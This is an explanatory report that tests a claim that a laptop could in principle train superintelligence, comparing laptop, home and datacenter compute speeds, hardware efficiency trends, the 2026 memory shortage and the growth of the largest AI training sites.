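# The computing gap between laptops and AI datacenters, and where AI training is feasible

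## The claim about laptops and the units needed to test it

Companies train the leading AI models in datacenters, on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips that work on a single model for weeks or months. A laptop does the same kind of arithmetic far more slowly. The ratio between the two speeds matters for policy because many proposals to slow or halt AI development would work by limiting large clusters, which are costly and hard to hide. Laptops are cheap and easy to hide, so a limit on clusters stops being effective once a laptop can do the same job.

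In 2026 Adam Scholl, a researcher at an organisation called Missing Measures, argued on the internet forum LessWrong that a laptop could probably, in principle, train a superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human ability. He still saw reason to control datacenters. He thought current training was so wasteful that fairly light controls, about as intrusive as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, might seriously slow AI down for now, and that humanity would be foolish not to use the time. He complained that people who discuss a halt tend to pass over how temporary this opportunity is.

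In the discussion that followed, one participant gave four rough speeds in floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s, with a question mark after each. The estimates were perhaps 10^13 FLOP/s for a laptop, 10^15 for a future top-end laptop, 10^20 for a large training cluster today and 10^23 for a future one. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so subtracting the exponents gives the gap between two machines in orders of magnitude. Today's cluster is about seven orders of magnitude (20 minus 13), or ten million times, faster than today's laptop.

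| Machines compared | Gap in orders of magnitude | Time the laptop needs for one second of the cluster's work |
|---|---|---|
| Future laptop and today's cluster | 5 | A little over a day |
| Today's laptop and today's cluster | 7 | About four months |
| Future laptop and future cluster | 8 | About three years |
| Today's laptop and future cluster | 10 | About 317 years |

The participant who supplied the numbers considered the gap sizable but not all that large. They argued that anyone confident that a datacenter could train superintelligence should mostly guess that a laptop could too, unless they have a detailed and accurate picture of why the requirement would fall between the two. The argument is reasonable if we know little about how much compute superintelligence needs. If the requirement could lie almost anywhere across thirty orders of magnitude, it will probably fall outside a range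 of seven or eight. Someone who thinks the requirement is near what the largest training runs already use has no reason to accept the inference.

### Work and speed

A language model is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. When training starts from scratch, the parameters have random values and the output is noise. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then measures how wrong the predictions were, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all the changes at once. A training run repeats these steps, one stretch after another, over an enormous amount of text.

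Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two are for making the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out the corrections. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is the Commission's figure.

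That figure is in FLOP, not FLOP per second (FLOP/s). FLOP measures the work in a job and FLOP/s the speed of a machine, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Writers often confuse the two, partly because the plural "FLOPs" is used for both. For example, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, wrongly defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, correctly gives the threshold in those guidelines as a total of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission presumes that a model able to generate text, images or video is general-purpose.

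The slip matters because 10^23 operations per second is the speed of the entire future cluster in the LessWrong estimate, while 10^23 operations is the work that cluster would finish in one second. At full speed, today's large cluster would need about 17 minutes to do the same work, and today's laptop would need about 317 years.

The largest runs go far beyond that threshold. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report as saying that they probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A cluster working at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters rated at that speed take longer because none trains at its full rated speed.

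### Precision and utilization

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shows how to convert a chip's rated speed into a realistic one. He uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that is now a common yardstick for AI computing. Its specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, meaning that the chip stores each number in 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but its rounding coarser. The listed speed also assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros in a fixed pattern. Training generally cannot use this shortcut, so Clark halves the figure to 1,979 trillion, an adjustment he says nobody could learn from the sheet.

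Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Clark assumes 40%, which leaves about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which is almost 4,000 years on one chip or about two weeks on 100,000 chips.

Many runs use 16-bit numbers instead, and at that precision the H100's peak halves again, to roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. In another of the Commission's examples in PPC Land, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time and, by the Commission's count, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing the FLOP by the time gives 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100, about half the 16-bit peak.

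Two people can correctly describe the same chip as doing 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit with sparsity) or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s (16-bit at 40% utilization). The LessWrong estimate has no stated precision or utilization. If its laptop figure is generous and its cluster figure is strict, the real gap today is closer to eight orders of magnitude than seven. In the reverse case, it is closer to six.

Estimates in powers of ten are useful for ruling things out by a wide margin, but not for settling close calls. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes the 10^20 FLOP/s cluster 29 days and the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop about 800,000 years, so the run is infeasible on the laptop even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. For a small model that might take a home machine either one year or ten, the same factor decides whether the run is worth attempting.

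### What "train" can mean

The 800,000-year figure is for training a model from random starting values, using methods as efficient as those behind the largest runs of 2025. People who expect much more from a laptop are often thinking of something other than training from scratch.

One is adapting an existing model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and continue training it on new material with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU's indicative rule, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is also useful for separating adaptation from training a new model. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP,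 a laptop running at 10^13 FLOP/s would need about a century to reach it. Anything a laptop does to a model of that size within a few years therefore counts as adaptation by this measure, and nearly all the compute in the result comes from somebody else's cluster.

A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion compared the claim to breeding a special strain of bacteria in a garage, which may be feasible but requires a strain to start from. The sceptic doubted that a laptop could get from random values to superintelligence, but found it plausible that someone could collect ready-made pieces and finish the job with weeks or months of laptop training.

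Running a finished model takes far less computation than either. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 7.6 billion operations for the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example. A laptop that performs 10^13 operations per second could therefore compute over a thousand tokens per second, though memory limits would keep the actual rate well below that. Training the same model on the same laptop would take around 240 years. Showing that small machines can run capable models is therefore very weak evidence that they can train them.

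People still confuse the two. One participant cited a forecast by the researcher Steven Byrnes as similar to Scholl's claim. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75% odds that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human level and human speed. He gave 85% odds that a high-end PC on sale in 2033 would be enough for human-level AGI at no less than a fifth of human speed. But he was explicitly estimating what it would take to run such a system. He also assumed that people already knew how to build it and had spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient.

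Running and training a model overlap in reinforcement learning, which developers now use as part of training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Every attempt requires running the model, so that computation counts toward the total for training. Another critic of the laptop claim thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to superintelligence, and that it would take a lot of computation.

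Training compute usually counts only the final run that produces the model, not the failed runs and experiments that taught the developers what to do. A method that runs on a laptop could therefore still have taken a datacenter to discover. One LessWrong participant distinguished between training on a single PC after expensive experimental work and doing so without that work, and read Scholl as predicting the latter. Scholl's statement that laptop training is possible "in principle" would hold even if the experimental work were needed, since it requires only that a suitable method exist.

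Researchers disagree about how much compute is needed to discover better AI algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the objection that software progress would stall without more hardware because finding better algorithms requires compute-heavy experiments. The paper finds this unconvincing and sees a good chance that compute would limit progress only late in a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, expecting the right approach to take little compute to train and little research effort to develop.

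Another concern is where training begins. A method that reached superintelligence on a laptop's worth of arithmetic might need most of the ability built in beforehand, and one critic thought the word "train" no longer fit such a case. The same concern applies to any method that trains with very little compute. The more its designers put in by hand or copy from elsewhere, the less the final FLOP count reflects what the whole project required.

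### A fixed level or a moving frontier

Claims about small machines also differ in what the machine is supposed to match. This could be a fixed level of ability, such as that of a particular model released this year, or the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time.

Reaching a fixed level of capability takes less training compute over time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as this reduction when it comes from better algorithms or better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. A rate measured for catch-up progress does not necessarily apply at the frontier, where there is no earlier model to copy or learn from.

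In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of frontier AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

By the four LessWrong speeds, today's laptop is seven orders of magnitude slower than today's cluster. The future laptop is five orders of magnitude slower than today's cluster, before any improvement in algorithms, and eight orders slower than the clusters of its own day. Better algorithms help a laptop repeat what today's cluster does much more than they help it keep up with the clusters of its own day, since the owners of those clusters can generally use the same algorithms.

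Which aim matters depends on the concern. A government worried about one dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon, should track the fixed level, because the ability remains just as dangerous when better models appear. A company worried about competitors will track the frontier. Scholl's claim concerns a fixed level, since superintelligence is defined by comparison with people and the standard doesn't change as machines improve. But no completed training run shows how much computation superintelligence requires, so the five, seven or eight orders of magnitude have to be subtracted from an unknown number.

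## Laptops and home machines, now and in future

The LessWrong participant who put today's laptop at 10^13 FLOP/s and a future top-end laptop at 10^15 didn't name a machine. The table below lists five machines that people could buy in late 2026. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers and assume full utilization, with no speedup from skipping zeros. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory.

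| Machine | 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop (14-inch MacBook Pro, M6 chip) | 1.1 to 2.0 × 10^13 | 16 GB | 153 GB/s | 70 W charger | $1,999 |
| Top Apple laptop (16-inch MacBook Pro, M5 Max chip) | about 6.6 × 10^13 | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 140 W charger | about $7,000 |
| Gaming laptop (Nvidia RTX 5090 Laptop chip) | 0.9 to 1.1 × 10^14 | 24 GB | about 900 GB/s | 95 to 150 W, graphics chip only | varies by laptop maker |
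| Desktop graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 2.1 × 10^14 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W, card only | $1,999 at launch, about $6,500 now |
| Small AI workstation (Nvidia DGX Spark) | about 6 × 10^13 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W | $4,699 |

An H100 datacenter chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly five times as fast as the desktop card and at least fifty times as fast as the ordinary laptop.

Some of these speeds are more certain than others. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists memory, bandwidth and chargers but no FLOP/s, so the M6 figure comes from an outside test. Bergach (2026), in *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS*, timed the chip on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training. The M6 reached 19.6 trillion operations per second on matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, but 11 trillion on matrices four times as wide. Bergach ran the test before Apple sold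 the M6 in a laptop, and a thin laptop may do slightly worse.

The hardware database HMC Tech, in *Apple 32-Core M5 Max*, estimates that the M5 Max with 40 graphics cores can do 66 trillion operations per second in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. It gives half as much for the older 16-bit format. Bergach's measurements support the higher number. The best result for the M6, which has 12 graphics cores, works out at about 1.6 trillion per core, and 40 such cores would reach about 65 trillion.

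The gaming laptop's figure is less reliable. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* rates the chip at 1.4 or 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second, depending on whether its power limit is 95 or 150 watts. Those are 4-bit ratings that count skipped zeros, and dividing them by 16 gives the 16-bit speeds in the table. The desktop RTX 5080 uses the same silicon, and Nvidia lists it at almost exactly the higher of those speeds, but with a power limit of 360 watts. A laptop probably can't hold that speed for long on 150 watts.

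### From the advertised speed to the usable one

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, but someone training a model on the card can expect about 84 trillion per second. The tables in Nvidia's description of the chip design show the reasons for most of the difference.

| What the figure counts | Trillions of operations per second |
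|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers, counting skipped zeros (advertised) | 3,352 |
| 4-bit numbers, every operation performed | 1,676 |
| 8-bit numbers, with 32-bit running totals | 419 |
| 16-bit numbers, with 32-bit running totals | 209.5 |
| The same at 40% utilization | 84 |

The first halving removes sparsity, which training generally can't use, and the next two steps restore precision. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, which is often enough for running a finished model. Training is harder because it makes many small corrections, which coarse rounding can wipe out. Moving from 4 bits to 16 cuts this card's speed by a factor of eight. Halving the speed with each doubling of the bits would account for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of two comes from how the card adds up its results. Each entry in a matrix product is the sum of thousands of products. Keeping the running total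 in 32 bits prevents rounding errors from piling up, but on the RTX 5090 it halves the speed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit totals, the card would do 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second instead of 209.5 trillion.

The last step applies the 40% utilization that Jack Clark assumed for datacenter chips, which gives a usable speed of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one fortieth of the advertised speed. A single card's utilization might be higher because it doesn't have to wait for thousands of others, or lower because it has less memory and slower links to the rest of the computer.

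Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark, a desktop box not much bigger than a paperback, at one petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second. This is a theoretical 4-bit speed using sparsity, according to a footnote in the datasheet (Nvidia, 2025). Dividing it by 16 gives about 6 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits. The ratings of a mid-range gaming card, the RTX 5070, support this estimate. The card has 6,144 cores, the same number Notebookcheck lists for the Spark, and Nvidia rates it at 988 trillion operations per second at 4 bits with sparsity and 61.7 trillion at 16 bits, which is also a factor of 16.

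Laptops are now advertised with the same headline figure. StorageReview (2026) reports that Nvidia rates its RTX Spark laptop chip at one petaflop of 4-bit performance, with up to 128 GB of memory. The chip has 6,144 cores and a rated power range of 45 to 80 watts. At 16 bits, it is still more than a factor of ten short of 10^15 operations per second.

Developers can recover some of this loss by training at lower precision. Eight-bit training is already in use, and researchers have proposed 4-bit methods. If the 4-bit methods worked well, a top gaming laptop could do nearly 10^15 useful operations per second today. But datacenter chips also speed up at low precision, so the change would do little to narrow the gap. Apple's laptops might even fall further behind because, according to a developer's tests in the forum thread *Apple A19/M5 GPU Neural Accelerators*, the M5 generation has no fast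 mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

### How memory slows a small machine

A chip has to wait for data to arrive from memory before it can work on it. In Bergach's tests, the M6's ordinary graphics units could perform 29 operations in the time it took to read one byte from main memory. Many calculations need far fewer operations per byte, so the arithmetic units sit idle. One example is the fast Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing. For a common size, memory limited it to 0.56 trillion operations per second on units that could do 4.4 trillion.

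Matrix multiplication is affected less because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations on roughly 134 million bytes of inputs and results, or about a thousand operations per byte. That is more than enough to keep the arithmetic units busy if the program holds the numbers close to them while it needs them. The M6 still lost almost half its speed at this size, possibly because each input matrix takes up 34 million bytes, about twice what fits in the chip's largest cache (a small, fast store between the processor and main memory).

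Adding up the speeds of all the processors in a laptop can mislead for the same reason. Besides its graphics cores, Apple's M5 chip has a Neural Engine, a unit meant mainly for running AI models. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports a peak of about 19.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second for it, though a single program reached only about 9.5 trillion. Counting both units doubles the laptop's theoretical speed, but the Neural Engine alone can take in data at about 145 GB/s, nearly everything the memory can supply. When Bergach ran the M6's graphics cores and its CPU's matrix unit together on a radar-imaging task, there was no speedup, because they shared one memory.

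The home machines in the table trade memory size against memory speed. The DGX Spark has four times as much memory as the RTX 5090 but less than a sixth of the bandwidth. The Spark can hold a much larger model, but the RTX 5090 can train a small one much faster.

With these corrections, 10^13 FLOP/s is a fair figure for an ordinary laptop but low for the fastest ones. At 40% of its best measured speed, the M6 would train at about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. By the same calculation, the M5 Max would reach about 2.6 × 10^13 and the gaming laptop up to 4.5 × 10^13, if their cooling allowed it. The choice of laptop therefore changes the gap with the cluster by about half an order of magnitude, too little to change any conclusion that depends on a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

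### Why watts matter more than dollars

A watt is one joule per second, so a machine's speed is the power it draws multiplied by the number of operations it performs per joule. A laptop's power can hardly grow, because nearly all of it turns into heat that has to escape through a thin case. Creative Strategies' *M5 Max* reports that the processor cores of an M5 Max laptop under load started at about 75 watts, then slowed as the chip warmed up and settled near 50. The graphics cores reached 80 watts only in short spikes. The battery also limits power, since the largest one Apple fits holds 100 watt-hours and would last an hour at 100 watts.

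If a laptop's power stays at around 100 watts, it gets faster only when its chips do more computation per joule. Cheaper chips lower the laptop's price but don't help its speed much. In a datacenter, they can increase the total computing power. If the price of chips halves, the owner can buy twice as many and do twice the work, provided there is enough electricity.

Datacenter chips have cost much more than the electricity to run them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. Performance per dollar is therefore a natural measure of progress for datacenters but a poor one for laptops.

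Desktops fall between laptops and datacenters. Nvidia raised the power limit of its top gaming card from 350 watts for the RTX 3090 to 450 for the RTX 4090 and 575 for the RTX 5090. An owner can also put several cards in one machine, as long as the household wiring can carry the load.

### How long from 10^13 to 10^15?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per dollar for AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 49% a year, a hundredfold gain would take eleven and a half years.

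Performance per watt has grown more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for graphics chips over the fifteen years before their paper, or about 29% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about 18 years.

Consumer cards have recently done worse than that. Dividing Nvidia's 16-bit speeds by its power limits gives 0.20 trillion operations per second per watt for the RTX 3090 of 2020, 0.37 for the RTX 4090 of 2022 and 0.36 for the RTX 5090 of 2025. The 80% gain with the RTX 4090 probably came from its move to a much finer manufacturing process. Efficiency then stalled, probably because the RTX 5090 stayed on that process. Nvidia made the newer card faster by using a bigger chip with a higher power limit. Over the whole period efficiency grew by 14% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take 34 years.

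Apple's laptops have improved faster. Yanko Design's *Apple just launched a MacBook Pro 24-hours before its MacBook Pro event* (2026) reports that the M6 model is up to 13 times faster than the M1 laptop of 2020 at processing AI prompts, a task that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. That is a gain of 53% a year, faster than the per-dollar trend for datacenter chips. But part of the gain came from a one-time change, the addition of matrix multiplication circuits to each graphics core, starting with the M5. On the M6, Bergach found these circuits 2.3 times as fast as the ordinary 16-bit units. Without that factor, the gain is about 33% a year, close to the older trend in performance per watt.

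The next table applies these rates to two starting points, a round 10^13 for an ordinary laptop and a peak of 1.1 × 10^14 for today's fastest gaming laptop.

| Trend | Gain per year | Years from 10^13 to 10^15 | Years from 1.1 × 10^14 to 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 49% | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Apple's basic laptop chip, without the one-time gain | 33% | 16 | 7.5 |
| Graphics chips, performance per watt | 29% | 18 | 8.5 |
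| Nvidia's top gaming card, performance per watt | 14% | 34 | 16 |

The date a laptop reaches a given speed depends as much on the starting point as on the rate of improvement. The LessWrong estimate runs from an ordinary laptop to a top-end one, and the best machines of 2026 have already covered about half of that distance. At the two middle rates, a top-end laptop would reach a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits around 2034 or 2035. If today's gaming laptops can hold only half their rated speed, sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s would take two or three years longer. An ordinary laptop would reach 10^15 FLOP/s in the early or middle 2040s.

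10^15 operations per second is a reasonable figure for a top-end laptop of the mid-2030s, but too high for the next few product generations. A 100-watt laptop would have to perform 10^13 operations per joule to reach it, about seven times as many as an H100 datacenter chip, which manages about 1.4 × 10^12.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Home buyers have not benefited from the falling cost of computing. Datacenter builders are buying so many memory chips that the makers of phones, laptops and graphics cards can't get enough. Memory made up about 35% of the cost of building a PC in early 2026, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier, according to HP figures reported by Tom's Hardware (2026).

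Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 and blamed memory supply in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). Apple raised prices across its Mac range in June. Its cheapest laptop, the MacBook Neo, went from $599 to $699, and the MacBook Air from $1,099 to $1,299 (Fortune, 2026). Apple still struggled to keep the Air in stock. MacRumors' *MacBook Air Experiencing 'Major' Shortage Despite $200 Price Increase* (2026) found the longest delays on versions with more memory, which are also more useful for AI.

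Prices rose most in dollars at the top of the range. According to *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* (Engadget, 2026), an M5 Max laptop with 128 GB of memory and the largest available drive cost $7,349 in March and $10,149 by the end of June, with no change in the hardware. Upgrading from 48 GB of memory to 128 GB now costs $2,000, more than a basic MacBook Pro.

Graphics card prices have risen even more steeply. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025. It cost $2,250 that September and $5,000 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Soon afterwards, the lowest price TechRadar found was $6,549 (*Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000*, 2026). When the retailer Newegg restocked the card, the cheapest air-cooled models cost at least three times the launch price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia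 RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A dollar spent on the best home card therefore buys about 70% less computing than it did at launch, even though datacenter chips came to offer more computing per dollar over the same period.

Ordinary laptops have changed little by this measure. The M6 MacBook Pro costs $400 (25%) more than the M5 model did a year earlier, and Apple says its graphics are up to 30% faster. It also comes with twice the storage.

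The memory shortage may last for much of the period in the projections. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the three big memory makers' new factories will produce in volume before late 2027. The chairman of SK Group, which controls one of the three, expects the shortage to run through 2030. Chips can still get more efficient, so the shortage doesn't directly slow the growth in operations per joule. But it makes machines with a lot of memory expensive, and memory limits how large a model a home machine can train. It may also delay new products. TechRadar reported only a rumour of a successor to the RTX 5090 in 2027, and doubted that it would be affordable.

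### How far chips can improve

The trend in efficiency can't continue forever, because every operation in a conventional chip uses some energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Real chips can't get very close to this floor. Ho and colleagues estimated how close chips might get with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They split the energy of an operation into the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them.

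They calculated the transistors' energy use by multiplying the energy per switch by the number of switches. A transistor operating at the Landauer minimum would make constant errors, so they allowed between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. They assumed that a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. The low end comes from the design of a bare 4-bit multiplier, and the high end allows for the control circuits around it. If only the transistors used energy, the limit would be between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

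The wires are a tighter constraint. The energy needed to charge them is proportional to their number, their length, their capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage. The capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Shorter wires and lower voltages would both save energy, but engineers can't lower the voltage indefinitely, because a transistor needs enough of it to separate "on" from "off" reliably.

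Ho and colleagues sampled many combinations of these values and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Their central estimate of the limit at 16 bits is then 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction.

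At that limit, a 100-watt laptop would perform about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or between 6 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^17 within one standard deviation. The 10^15 FLOP/s laptop therefore appears physically possible, but a laptop as fast as today's large cluster is much less likely. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the cluster would still be about 3,000 times as fast as a laptop with all the improvement conventional chips are likely to offer. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2043.

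Laptops may well stop short of this limit. It is optimistic because, of the wires, Ho and colleagues counted only those inside the arithmetic units. By their figures for current hardware, reading one 16-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as more than 500 16-bit operations. A real laptop has to power both memory reads and calculations with the same 100 watts.

Even at the Landauer limit, a laptop would not quite match today's cluster. If a 4-bit operation switched only 30 transistors, each switch used the minimum possible energy, and the wires and memory used none, then with the same scaling to 16 bits, a 100-watt machine would reach about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, compared with the cluster's 10^20.

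The floor applies only to computers that erase information, as all ordinary ones do. Reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy stored in each transistor instead of releasing it as heat, could in principle go below the floor. Ho and colleagues left them out of the estimate, along with analogue and optical chips, because chip designers would have to rework their devices substantially to use these alternatives.

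## Training clusters now and the datacenters planned to 2030

The LessWrong estimate puts a large training cluster today at 10^20 FLOP/s. That was about right in September 2024, when the largest AI datacenter had the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100 chips. The largest site in late 2026 is about eleven times as fast, which widens the gap with an ordinary laptop from seven orders of magnitude to nearly eight.

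### How to measure a cluster

A cluster's peak speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. According to Elon Musk, Colossus 1, a datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 H100s and 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网, *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心*, 2026). A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the site's peak speed is roughly that of 275,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the figure at 280,000.

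Many owners don't publish chip counts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains how to estimate them from a site's power capacity. Epoch AI uses satellite images to count the chillers and fans that cool the chips. From this equipment, it estimates the site's IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone, and compares the result with permits and company statements. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. About 80% of the time, the IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

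There is evidence of both kinds for Colossus 2, also in Memphis. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI. SpaceX listed the hardware in the filing it made before selling shares to the public: 110,000 GB200 chips using about 210 megawatts (MW), 110,000 of the similar GB300 using 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s using over 400 MW. The total is at least 440,000 chips and about 830 MW.

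Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares the filing with aerial images. In September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, which fits the first batch. By mid-June 2026 it had cooling for about 850 MW and generating capacity for about 900 MW. Epoch AI therefore lists the site as operational with all 440,000 chips and 946 MW of IT power, by its own slightly broader measure of power.

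Companies tend to announce datacenter capacity before they finish building it. The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had passed one gigawatt (GW). Satellite images showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI puts the IT power that month at 239 MW.

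Musk gave still higher figures in September 2026, when he said that Colossus 2 was running 550,000 chips and would add 660,000 by the end of December, according to 凤凰网. The 550,000 chips would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, close to the 1.5 million on Epoch AI's trends page in November. Epoch AI's record for the site still lists 1.11 million. With the additions, Colossus 2 would need about 2.6 GW at its present power per chip, but Epoch AI projects only 1.5 GW for early 2027. The calculations below use 1.11 million because the filing and the images both support it, but the current figure could be a third higher.

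Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives Colossus 2 a peak of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits. The laptop speeds given earlier are for 16 bits. Colossus 2's chips run half as fast at that precision, so its comparable peak is 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 55 million to 100 million times the speed of an ordinary MacBook Pro and about 10 million times that of the fastest gaming laptop.

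A datacenter's speed is only a rough guide to how much computing power one training run can use. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI, and any of them may divide its share of the chips among several jobs. A developer can also link several datacenters for one run, though Epoch AI says this is uncommon and that nobody has demonstrated it at the largest scale.

### The largest sites

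Epoch AI tracks which datacenter has the most computing capacity at any time. The table shows some of the record holders, with Epoch's projections for 2027 and 2028.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Peak 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 4.0 × 10^20 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 5.9 × 10^20 |
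| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 9.3 × 10^20 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 7.3 × 10^21 |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the ten records from August 2024 to May 2026. The record grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Because there are only ten data points and each is uncertain, the researchers also refitted the curve 1,000 times with random errors added to the data. Most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

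Laptop chips have been improving by roughly 30% a year. If that rate and the growth rate of the largest site both continued, the gap between the largest site and a laptop would grow about tenfold every two and a half years.

Based on the sites under construction, growth looks somewhat slower than the fitted curve. Epoch AI expects nothing much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open. But going from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028 means doubling about every eleven months, and the fitted curve reaches over 5 million by then.

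The projected dates may also slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. In early April the site had only 490 MW of IT power. Epoch AI also forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully running by September 2027, but now expects that in the second quarter of 2028.

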